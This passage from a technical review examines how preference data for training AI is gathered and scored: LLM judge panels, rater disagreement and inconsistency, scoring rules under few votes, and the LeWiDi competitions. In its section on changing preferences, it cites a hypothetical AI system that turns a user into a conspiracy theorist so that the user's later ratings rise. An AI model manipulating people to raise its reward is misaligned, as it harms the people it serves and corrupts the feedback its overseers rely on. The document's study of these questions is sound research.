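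Expert panels extend the approach to tasks without an answer key. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, combines ratings from several AI judges without using human labels, then compares the results with human ratings. The method assumes that each item has a hidden quality θ, and that judge j gives it a rating of at least k with probability

σ(α_j θ − β_{j,k}).

A judge with a large α responds sharply to quality and so gets more weight. The thresholds β allow for strict or lenient judges. The method estimates all of these from the judges' ratings alone. With five judges, its rank correlation with three experts' ratings of news summaries was 0.56, compared with 0.52 for a plain average of the judges' scores. On translations scored by professionals, the correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.42 for the average.

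The hidden quality in such a model is whatever the judges' ratings have in common. If all five judges overrate long answers, the method will count length as quality and give the most weight to the judges who favor length most. Detecting this error requires labels from outside the panel.

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, uses reference labels, such as the objectively correct response in a benchmark pair, to turn a panel's votes into a probability that should be calibrated to those labels. Li fits the method on half of the labelled comparisons and tests it on the other half.

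Each judge's record in the first half determines its weight. If a judge was right m times out of n, its vote multiplies the odds of the response it picks by (m + 1)/(n − m + 1). For a judge that was right 90 times out of 100, this factor is 91/11, or about 8.3. For one that was right 30 times out of 100, it is 31/71, so a vote for B multiplies the odds of A by about 2.3, as much as a vote for A from a judge that was right 70 times out of 100. If the first judge picks A, the second picks B, and A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds of A are 8.3 × 2.3 ≈ 19, or a probability of 95%.

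This figure is usually too confident because it assumes independent errors. The main correction is a curve fitted to the reference labels,

σ(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c),

which leaves p unchanged when a = b = 1 and c = 0. If A is the reference answer in only 80% of the comparisons with a raw figure of 95%, the curve should lower 95% to about 80%. Li recommends keeping weak judges on the panel and proves that an extra judge can't worsen the best achievable Brier or log score, because a forecaster who knew how the votes relate to the label could always ignore that judge.

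The theory is sound, but the reported results look too good. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of 350 pairs with objectively correct answers, fitting the curve raised accuracy from 74% to 99.9%, and raised the accuracy of a plain majority vote from 70% to 100%. Such a curve adjusts confidence and can move the cut-off between A and B, but it adds almost no information about which comparisons the panel got wrong. The data may have recorded each vote as right or wrong. The label to predict would then always be "right", and a curve that gave near-certainty to everything would score almost perfectly. Unless a check of the data rules this out, the scores aren't good evidence for the method. Li also restricts the claim to benchmarks that already have reference labels.

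Hossain and colleagues use trusted labels more modestly. They recommend using about 100 to estimate the judges' accuracy, find which errors the judges share, and choose a voting rule. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, their procedure selected a plain majority vote every time. The labels still help an analyst interpret the votes. With ten judges built from five open models, treating every vote as independent evidence made one set of responses look significantly better in up to 28% of samples where a test that allowed for shared errors found no significant difference.

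### Can anyone check the verdict, and who defines it?

A critic can object that a claim about an unobservable target is impossible to check. Defenders can reply that researchers can test a procedure for reaching verdicts by trying it on questions with known answers, then use it where the answers are unknown. Palod's experiment is a small test of one such procedure, showing people arguments for and against an answer. The reply assumes that a procedure that works on exam problems also works on questions nobody can check. Training a model can also make an earlier test result unreliable. Wen's evaluators were wrong about 31% of programs before the model's reinforcement learning and 46% afterwards, so a developer would have to repeat the test on answers from the trained model.

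Some questions may have no verdict to find. Ten well-informed people may still disagree about which of two poems is better, and a person's own values can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates this influence at −100 beforehand and +100 afterwards. A system that maximizes Bob's ratings at each moment takes the −100 once and then gets +100 at every later step, for a total of +100 over three steps. Asking what Bob would endorse doesn't settle which rating to use, because each version of Bob wants the system to follow his own view even when he holds the other one.

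Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing evaluations should count. Each rule either encouraged the system to influence people in undesirable ways or made it so cautious that its best option in many settings was to do nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the related problem that it is unclear which preferences should have authority, since people have preferences at several levels and over different time spans, and form some of them while using AI systems.

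One reply is to use V only for the parts of a question that have an answer. Whether a link works or a legal deadline is correct doesn't depend on taste, even if the choice between two helpful letters does. Another reply is to idealize the raters without requiring them to agree. Suppose everyone in the parking-fine example learns about the dead link, and support for A falls from 70% to 20%. The 50-point fall shows how much the missing information mattered, and the remaining 20% may have different priorities. The target is then once again a population split, but among informed people. Carroll and colleagues add that people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count, and suggest that AI systems might too.

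The most political objection is that whoever defines the ideal judge can overrule the actual ones. A developer that dislikes what raters chose can always claim that wiser people would have chosen differently. Appointing experts doesn't remove this power, because experts often disagree, as those in MultiPref did, so the choice of expert can decide the verdict.

Defenders can point out that choosing a population of raters also gives a developer power. A better safeguard is to accept only idealizations that someone can carry out. If a developer believes that people chose A because they missed the dead link, it can tell new raters about the link and ask them to compare the same responses. If most still prefer A, the claim about better-informed judges was wrong. This works well for factual defects, but nobody can test what a person would endorse after years of reflection this way, so that version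 of V depends most on the opinions of whoever describes it.

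## Whether disagreement among raters is information or error

Raters may split because some of them missed a fact or because they want different things. On the parking-fine question, the seven raters who chose response A may have overlooked the dead link, or the three who chose B may like short replies. Telling new raters about the link would test the first explanation. If mistakes cause the split, the vote is a noisy measurement of the idealized verdict, and a model should correct for the noise. If differences in taste or values cause it, the model should predict the split itself. The votes alone can't show which explanation is right, because the tally is 7–3 in either case.

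*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for differences among plausible labels. It avoids the word "disagreement," which implies that the views can't all be right.

### What divides raters on chatbot answers

Zhang and colleagues examined the individual votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as having diverging preferences if raters disagreed about the better response and at least one vote was stronger than a slight preference. These pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who strongly preferred it.

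The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to about 160.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
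| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response, such as invented facts | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference instead of mistakes by raters. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text of each pair without asking the raters for their reasons. When three of the researchers labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately on the causes (a kappa of about 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). A preference for length can also be a mistake, if a rater takes extra words as a sign of accuracy. None of the ten categories covers misreading a response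 or clicking the wrong button, so the method couldn't detect these errors.

The category for errors covers faults in the responses. Some raters may have missed a fault that others noticed, in which case better-informed raters would agree more. Or they may have noticed the fault but cared less about it. The pairs in this category, 14% and 24% of those examined, are the clearest candidates for having a correct verdict that the disagreement hides.

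The amount of disagreement doesn't show whether it is information or error either. Suppose every pair in MultiPref had a better response and each rater independently picked it 88% of the time. All four raters would agree on about 60% of pairs and split on the other 40%, close to the observed 39%. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) treats disagreement in this dataset as rater error. It estimates a reliability score for each rater, averaging 0.646, and gives less weight to low-scoring raters' votes. But a low score, like Ben's low scale, may reflect unusual tastes.

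*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) discards logically inconsistent labels as errors and models the remaining differences as genuine. In its example of a genuine difference, one rater grades two responses "good" and "normal" while another grades them "good" and "bad". Both raters put the same response first, so this definition doesn't cover the 7–3 vote on the parking fine.

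### Answers without a settled preference

Both explanations assume that each rater had a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research to argue that raters often lack one, especially on questions about values. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated, which suggests that many had no opinion and answered anyway. Other people form a preference during the task from whatever stands out. They may choose A over B in a direct comparison but give B the higher score on a numerical scale, or react differently to the same outcome when it is described as "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality".

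Raters can also read the question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Their votes would then differ even if they had the same values, and clearer instructions might remove the disagreement. Experts don't necessarily share a reading either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement among mental-health experts to their different frameworks and norms.

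In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings from 75 countries, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person gave identical exchanges scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as answers without any preference and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. They judged this from the content of the exchange, reasoning that nobody has a real preference about a greeting. Because they selected only inconsistent cases, these numbers don't show how common inconsistency is.

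Their main measure uses PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme with at least five ratings, they computed

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores.

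If the variance is 200 within the theme and 800 in the random sets, the ratio is 0.25, so the theme largely determines how harmful this rater finds a request. A ratio of 1 means the theme makes no difference. Most raters had an average ratio below 1.

The paper reports that removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm label on 18.6% of requests and moves average ratings by 13.2 points. But 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half raises the overall average by 6.6 points. The 18.6% figure comes from simulated panels of five raters. In the appendix, 17 labels change when only the consistent half votes and 11 change when only the inconsistent half votes, but the paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

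A rater can have a high ratio without being confused, because the measure compares scores for different requests. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a question about objects used for self-injury is less harmful if the writer wants to avoid the risks. A rater who draws many such distinctions will spread their scores widely within the theme and so have a high ratio. Inconsistent raters may also seem more permissive because they recognize when a request on an alarming subject is harmless.

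### Whether inconsistency shows that no preference exists

Asking the same person to judge the same pair again is a better test. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

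A rate of 68% is compatible with a weak preference in every comparison. If people choose their usual favourite 80% of the time, two choices match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. But the rate would also be 68% if people had a firm preference in 36% of comparisons and chose at random in the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. The two explanations would be hard to distinguish even with four choices per comparison, because all four would match 41% of the time under the first and 44% under the second.

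A person who chooses inconsistently may therefore still have a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. People can also change their standards. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), an annotator re-rated some images after six months. Most changes were small, and the examples suggest that the annotator had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people and places.

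Consistency doesn't prove much either. A rater who always picks the longer response without reading it would pass any test based on repeated choices, and so would one who misunderstood the instructions.

### Asking raters to check their own reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, separate errors from valid variation by asking annotators to review their own work. In the first round, four annotators gave each of 500 ChaosNLI items one or more labels (correct, incorrect or neither) and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the reasons, with names removed, for each item and judged whether each reason made sense. A label counts as an error if none of the people who gave it still endorsed their own reason.

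In one item, the text says that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and annotators judged the statement that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled the statement "correct", but in the second round all four annotators, including that one, rejected the reason for the label. Another chose "incorrect" because the text mentions cents and not dollars, but later rejected that reason too. Both labels count as errors under the rule, although two of the four annotators accepted the reason for the second.

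| | Agreement between annotators (1 = perfect) | Different labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Only reasons the writer still accepts | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Only reasons most of the others accept | 0.69 | 1.28 |

Annotators stood by 89% of their reasons. Removing the rest closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect agreement, so error by the annotators' own standards explains some of the disagreement but not most of it. The proportions may differ for other tasks, because ChaosNLI's items are unusually contested. In the second round, annotators also saw their colleagues' arguments, which may have persuaded them. The second round therefore measures what people endorse after some reflection, which is close to one version of the idealized verdict. In the parking fine example, a rater who wrote that A links to the official form might withdraw that reason after reading a colleague's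 note that the link is dead.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used these data to estimate how much variation comes from an item's difficulty, an annotator's lasting habits, passing influences such as tiredness, and the annotator's own interpretation of the item. When the consensus label served as the truth, ambiguous items had nine times the odds of an error. This is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotations. When each annotator's later judgment served as the truth, so that an error meant a label the annotator later changed, ambiguous items had about a third lower odds of an error.

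Chew and colleagues conclude that individual interpretations describe the data better than a single truth, though they call this evidence, not proof. Their estimates are more mixed. When annotators judged the written reasons, the variance was 1.16 for the judge's strictness, 0.94 for the item, and 0.23 for the pairing of writer and judge. A large variance between pairings would suggest that some people share an interpretation that others don't, but the observed variance is small, and four of the 16 pairings are people judging their own reasons.

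### What a majority label can hide

A vote for A over B doesn't mean that the voter found B unacceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people per prompt. One example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be given as 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), most of the three people accepted at least two responses, so keeping only the most popular one would discard at least one other that most of them accepted.

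The 79% figure is weaker evidence for distinct cultural viewpoints than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, a given response would have won a majority 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such responses. The observed figure shows that people often accept several answers when the format allows it. The researchers rely on participants' written reasons to show that particular answers are valid within particular communities.

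Majority labels also hide disagreement about where to draw the line between categories. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on almost half of the posts. In 42.6% of the divided posts in the test set, all three considered the post harmful but disagreed about whether it was hateful or merely offensive. Taking the majority label discards either the stricter or the more lenient opinion.

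The annotators had also highlighted the words that justified their labels, which gives some evidence about whether they were careless. The words two people highlighted overlapped about as much when their labels differed (0.59 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1) as when their labels matched (0.57). People who disagreed had apparently noticed the same evidence but judged its severity differently. But someone with no settled threshold could also highlight the same words every time and choose "hateful" one day and "offensive" the next. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three annotators per post aren't enough to separate real differences in threshold from noise.

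### Variation within a rater and between raters

Suppose the ten raters compare the parking-fine answers again a month later and the vote is again 7–3. The same seven people may have chosen A both times. Or every rater may have a 70% chance of choosing A on any given day, in which case only about six of the ten would repeat their earlier choice, since 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The population split is 0.7 in both cases, but a majority label goes against a lasting minority only in the first, where the same three people prefer the other answer each time.

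Repeated votes from the same raters can measure how much of the disagreement is lasting. Half the rate at which raters contradict themselves estimates the variance within raters, and half the rate at which two raters contradict each other estimates the total variance. If raters contradict themselves on 32% of comparisons and each other on 40%, the variance within raters is 0.16 out of a total of 0.20, so lasting differences between people account for a fifth of the total. If raters contradict themselves on 10% of comparisons and each other still on 40%, lasting differences account for three quarters.

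This calculation needs several raters who each judge the same comparison at least twice, far enough apart to forget their first answer. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several raters per comparison but only one judgment from each. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has repeated judgments, but participants compared answers to their own queries, so nobody else judged the same pairs. Demographic data can't substitute for the missing judgments, because *Who and What?* (2026) suggests that much of the variation in labels comes from how individuals react to particular items, not from annotator characteristics alone.

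The few available measurements differ by task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters who scored the similarity of two responses barely changed their scores on repeated pairs, but agreement between raters was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form, so most of their disagreement is probably lasting. By contrast, *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and labelled the function of each. Over several months, the expert put the breaks in similar places, but the labels agreed only weakly from one reading to the next (0.17 to 0.29), even though the expert had devised them.

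Variation in a single rater's judgments isn't always random. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how working conditions might shift a rater's judgments in a consistent direction. If the same conditions affect many raters, averaging their votes won't remove the shift.

Repeated votes also can't show whether a rater's persistent view is a mistake or a matter of taste. To find out, a developer has to change what the raters know and see who changes their vote.

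| Why a rater chose A | Chooses A again? | Chooses A after learning about the dead link? |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked at random | Half the time | Half the time |
| Never opens links | Yes | Probably not |
| Thought "helpful" meant thorough | Yes | Perhaps, but clearer instructions might change the vote |
| Values a thorough answer more than a working link | Yes | Yes |

Repeated judgments cost money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that they can encourage carelessness and lower standards in tired annotators. But Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only 5% to 8% of each rater's items, and 5% would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of personal preferences about how robots should behave, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios and gives more weight to participants whose answers are stable. Twenty repeats are too few to measure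 one person's consistency precisely. If the true figure were 80%, the estimate would typically be off by nine percentage points. Pooling the repeats from 100 raters would give an estimate of their average consistency to within one or two points.

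## How predictions are scored when raters disagree

Suppose a developer decides that the 7–3 vote on the parking-fine question reflects lasting differences between people, and wants a model to predict that split. The model gives response A, the majority's choice, a probability of 0.9. This is too confident, and the developer needs to measure the error. Researchers use several measures, and two of them can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. Some also give the best score to a wrong prediction when each comparison has only a few votes, as in most preference data.

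### The measures on one comparison

Assume first that the developer knows the population split exactly. It is π = 0.7, and the model's prediction is f = 0.9. Cross-entropy is the log score averaged over the raters:

−π ln f − (1 − π) ln(1 − f) = 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.765.

If 70% of raters choose a label, a perfect prediction of 0.7 has a cross-entropy of 0.611. This is the entropy of the split, H(π) = −π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π), where π is the share of raters who chose the label. Entropy is 0 when raters are unanimous and 0.693 when they divide evenly. KL divergence subtracts the entropy from the cross-entropy, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and a prediction of 0.9 scores 0.765 − 0.611 = 0.154.

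Manhattan distance adds up the absolute errors over the labels, which here gives |0.9 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.3| = 0.4. Total variation distance is half of that, 0.2, and equals the largest error the model makes in the probability of any label or group of labels. Baan and colleagues use it to measure how closely the model's distribution matches the human one on each item.

They add two coarser measures. One is the difference in entropy, H(f) − H(π) = 0.325 − 0.611 = −0.286, which is negative because the model's distribution is more concentrated than the raters'. The other is a ranking score, the share of items on which the model ranks all the labels in the same order as the raters. The next table compares the prediction of 0.9 with two others.

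| Measure, for a true split of 0.7 | Prediction 0.9 | Prediction 0.5 | Prediction 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.950 |
| KL divergence | 0.154 | 0.082 | 0.339 |
| Squared error | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Manhattan distance | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total variation distance | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Difference in entropy | −0.286 | 0.082 | 0 |
| Same order as the raters | Yes | Tie | No |

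If 70% of raters choose a response, predictions of 0.9 and 0.5 are equally far from the split, but cross-entropy scores 0.5 as better because it penalizes confident errors more heavily, while the ranking score rates 0.9 as better. A prediction of 0.3 gets a perfect entropy score even though it favours the minority response, so the entropy score is useful only alongside other measures. On ChaosNLI, the RoBERTa model that Baan and colleagues tested picked the majority label on 74% of items but ranked all three labels correctly on only 62%. Temperature scaling changed the average difference between the model's entropy and the raters' from −0.26 to 0.12, so its predictions went from overconfident to underconfident.

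Rating scales need a measure that takes account of how far apart the labels are. Suppose 70% of people give a response 5 out of 5 and 30% give it 4, while a model predicts 90% and 10%. The total variation distance is 0.2. It is still 0.2 if the minority gives the response 1 instead of 4 and the model puts its 10% there, although the model has now underestimated a much stronger objection. Wasserstein distance multiplies the misplaced probability by the number of steps it would have to move, which gives 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 in the first case and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 in the second. In general it is

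Σ |F(k) − G(k)|,

where F(k) and G(k) are the actual and predicted shares of ratings at or below k, and the sum runs over the points of the scale.

None of these measures depends on who cast which vote. When the target is each rater's vote, the simplest measure is the error rate, the share of raters whose vote the model gets wrong. If seven of ten raters chose A and three chose B, a single probability of 0.9 for A doesn't distinguish between them, so the natural guess is that all ten will choose A, which gives an error rate of 0.3. Another system might correctly predict the split of seven to three but assign the three votes for B to people who chose A, which makes it wrong about six of the ten raters. For numerical ratings, the usual measure divides each miss by the range of the scale. Predicting 4 for someone who gave a 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 then gives an error of 2/4 = 0.5.

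### What changes with only a few votes

In practice the developer doesn't know π, only the share of k raters who chose A. With one rater, that share is either 1 or 0. If the true split is 0.7, a model that reports 0.7 is off by 0.3 when the rater chooses A and by 0.7 when the rater chooses B. Its average total variation distance is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A model that reports 1 is off by 0 when the rater chooses A and by 1 when the rater chooses B, which averages 0.30, so the model that wrongly predicts unanimity gets the better score.

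The average absolute error is lowest when the prediction equals the median of the observed share, while the average squared error is lowest when it equals the mean. If each rater has a 70% chance of voting for A, the mean is 0.7 however many people vote, but the median changes with the number of votes. With five raters, the chance of at most three votes for A is 47% and the chance of at most four is 83%, so the median is four votes out of five, or 0.8.

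| Votes per comparison | Report with the best expected distance | Its expected distance | Expected distance when reporting 0.7 | Expected squared error when reporting 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.300 | 0.420 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.290 | 0.294 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.170 | 0.185 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.002 |

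The distances in the table are total variation distances. Manhattan distances are twice as large and have the same best reports. The gain from misreporting is large with one vote and small with two or more, but the distortion is systematic. With five votes per comparison, the best report is always a multiple of 0.2, and it is 1.0 for every split above 0.87. A model tuned to this measure would learn to predict unanimity wherever fewer than about 13% of people dissent.

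Baan and colleagues' distance is not a proper scoring rule when the prediction is compared with a sample of votes, as the first row of the table shows. They say that it is one, and list this as an advantage over ECE. The distance does reward reporting the true probability if the analyst compares the prediction with the exact split, but so does any distance that is zero only for a perfect match. The mistake hardly affects their results, because ChaosNLI has 100 votes per item. It would matter to anyone who used the distance on MultiPref, which has four raters per comparison, or on ordinary preference data, which has one.

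Squared error and cross-entropy are both best when the model predicts 0.7, for any number of votes. The same is true of KL divergence as given above, because the entropy it subtracts doesn't depend on the model. It isn't true if the analyst swaps the prediction and the votes, because the divergence is then infinite whenever the sampled raters all agree and the model gives the other response any probability.

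The coarser measures can also mis-score predictions when each item has few votes. Five votes drawn from a population that is 70% A and 30% B have an average entropy of 0.49, compared with 0.61 for the population itself, so a perfect prediction looks too uncertain. The ranking score marks a perfect prediction wrong 16% of the time, when most of the five votes are for B. Wasserstein distance has the same fault as Manhattan distance because it also adds up absolute differences. With one rating per item, the prediction with the best expected score puts all its probability on the population's median rating.

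### The best score a perfect model could get

Votes are a sample, so even a perfect model doesn't match them exactly. Its score is the noise ceiling, which developers need to judge how much their model can still improve. For squared error, the ceiling on one comparison is the sampling variance π(1 − π)/k, shown in the last column of the table.

An analyst can estimate this variance from the votes as s(1 − s)/(k − 1), where s is the observed share and k is the number of votes. For seven votes out of ten, that is 0.21/9 ≈ 0.023. A prediction of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.04 against the tally, and subtracting the variance leaves an estimated squared distance of 0.017 from the population split. The estimate is very rough for a single comparison and can be negative, but the errors cancel out when averaged over thousands of comparisons.

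No such correction exists for Manhattan distance. The expected value of anything computed from k votes is a polynomial in π, and |f − π| isn't a polynomial because its graph has a corner where π equals f. An analyst therefore can't separate a model's error from the sampling noise in a Manhattan score without assumptions about how the true splits are distributed.

Another approach is to compare a model's score with that of a panel of people. Baan and colleagues built their benchmark, described earlier, from 20 of the 100 votes on each item. They describe it as the best a classifier can realistically do, but a model could beat it. On an item that divides people 70/30, the share among 20 votes typically differs from the share among all 100 by nine percentage points, if no vote is drawn twice. A model that predicted the population split exactly would typically differ from the 100-vote share by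 less than five points. The benchmark's error is also smaller because its 20 votes are among the 100 it is scored against. Against 100 new votes, its typical error would be 11 points.

### Three competitions on learning from disagreement

The Learning With Disagreements competitions (LeWiDi) gave research teams the same datasets, which kept every annotator's label, and scored their predictions on hidden test items. The organizers changed the scoring each time. In 2021 they used six existing datasets of text and images. They scored systems against the majority labels using F1, a measure related to accuracy, and against the distribution of votes using cross-entropy. More than 100 teams downloaded the data, but very few submitted predictions.

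The second edition, described in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023), covered only subjective judgments about hate speech, sexism, abuse and offensive language. The organizers explain that one can't assume a "truth" exists in such tasks, so they made cross-entropy the main measure and reported F1 only as extra information. In one dataset, three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three other people judged tweets about Brexit and immigration. Whenever the two groups completely disagreed, the immigrants had marked hate speech and the others had not.

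The largest dataset had 10,753 tweets, each judged for offensiveness by five crowdworkers. Three of the 30 teams tied for first place on it with a cross-entropy of 0.472. The baseline, which predicted the most common label for every tweet with certainty, scored 7.385. A prediction that gives zero probability to a label somebody chose has an infinite cross-entropy. The baseline's score can therefore be finite only if the scoring program replaced zero with some tiny number, and the size of the score depends mostly on which number it used.

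The noise ceiling helps to interpret the winning score. The raters were unanimous on 42% of the tweets and split 4–1 and 3–2 on almost 30% each. The recorded votes therefore have an average entropy of about 0.34, which is the lowest score any prediction could get. The winners scored about 0.13 above this minimum. Even a forecaster who knew the exact population split would score 0.11 to 0.12 above it on any tweet with between 10% and 90% of people on one side, and closer to it on tweets that nearly everyone judges alike. If the test tweets resemble the whole dataset, much of the winners' remaining error may have been sampling noise.

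The third edition of LeWiDi dropped cross-entropy. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 assessment by Giulia Rizzi and others, which found that cross-entropy has several counterintuitive properties and that Manhattan and Euclidean distance suit two-label tasks better. Cross-entropy can give a poor prediction on one item a better score than a perfect prediction on another. If all raters choose the same label and a model gives that label a probability of 0.6, the cross-entropy is 0.51. A perfect prediction on an item that splits 70/30 has a cross-entropy of 0.61, which is worse because lower scores are better.

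With two labels, Euclidean distance is Manhattan distance multiplied by a constant (1/√2 ≈ 0.71), so the best report under both is the median of the sampled votes. Squaring the Euclidean distance would make the true split the best report and keep the replacement's advantages of being bounded and zero for an exact match.

The 2025 competition used four datasets.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Items | Annotators per item | Annotators in total |
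|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | How sarcastic a response is, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 4 to 6 | 872 |
| MultiPICo | Whether a reply is ironic, in nine languages | 18,778 | About 5 | 506 |
| Paraphrase | How closely two questions match, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 4 |
| VariErr NLI | Whether a statement follows from a text | 500 | 4 | 4 |

Teams could predict the distribution of labels on each item, the label each named annotator gave, or both. For distributions, the organizers used Wasserstein distance on the two datasets with rating scales and Manhattan distance on the other two. For individual annotators, they used the distance between the predicted and actual ratings, divided by the range of the scale, on the rating datasets and the error rate on the others. They averaged the measures over the three labels in VariErr NLI because its annotators could choose more than one.

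Opt-ICL, a system by Taylor Sorensen and Yejin Choi, came first overall in both tasks. It used a fine-tuned language model, prompted with as many of an annotator's past judgments as possible, to predict how that person would label a new item. DeMeVa, which Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, came second. It used GPT-4o without further training, prompted with ten past judgments per annotator. The third system, twinhter, used a much smaller BERT model trained on pairs of a text and an annotator. In the next table, lower scores are better, and the first column of results comes from always giving the most frequent answer in the training data.

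| Task and dataset | Most frequent answer | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split, sarcasm | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.835 |
| Split, irony | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.469 | 0.447 |
| Split, paraphrase | 3.231 | 1.200 | 1.120 | 0.983 |
| Split, VariErr NLI | 0.595 | 0.449 | 0.382 | 0.233 |
| Individuals, sarcasm | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 |
| Individuals, irony | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 |
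| Individuals, paraphrase | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 |
| Individuals, VariErr NLI | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 |

The improvement over the baseline was smallest for irony, where only Opt-ICL predicted individual votes significantly better than the baseline. The organizers think this may be due to the large number of annotators. The split scores on irony also look worse than they are. With five votes, even a perfect prediction would have an average Manhattan distance of 0.35 on a post that divides people 70/30, and 0.24 on one that divides them 90/10. The winner's 0.422 should be compared with the best achievable distance, but the leaderboard includes only the random and most-frequent baselines.

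### Building the split from individual votes

All three leading systems predicted each annotator's label and then combined these predictions into a split. Leonardelli and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding annotators' behaviour improves predictions overall. In the 2023 competition, Vitsakis and colleagues had found that predicting individuals made their splits worse. Their model had a separate output for each annotator, and putting each annotator's past judgments in the prompt may work better. Opt-ICL's developers found that including these judgments produced large gains, while demographic information had almost no effect.

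The ranking doesn't establish that the indirect route is better, because no two systems differed only in that respect. Two systems that didn't model individual annotators also tied for first place at predicting the split, on one dataset each. One, on VariErr NLI, had a language model write 128 explanations per item and measured how much they conflicted. The other, PromotionGo, tied with Opt-ICL on irony at 0.428. Its developers trained it to minimize absolute error, to match the competition's measure. With about five votes per post, this loss pushes predictions towards the median share and away from the true split. They also enlarged the training data and averaged several models, so we don't know how much the loss contributed.

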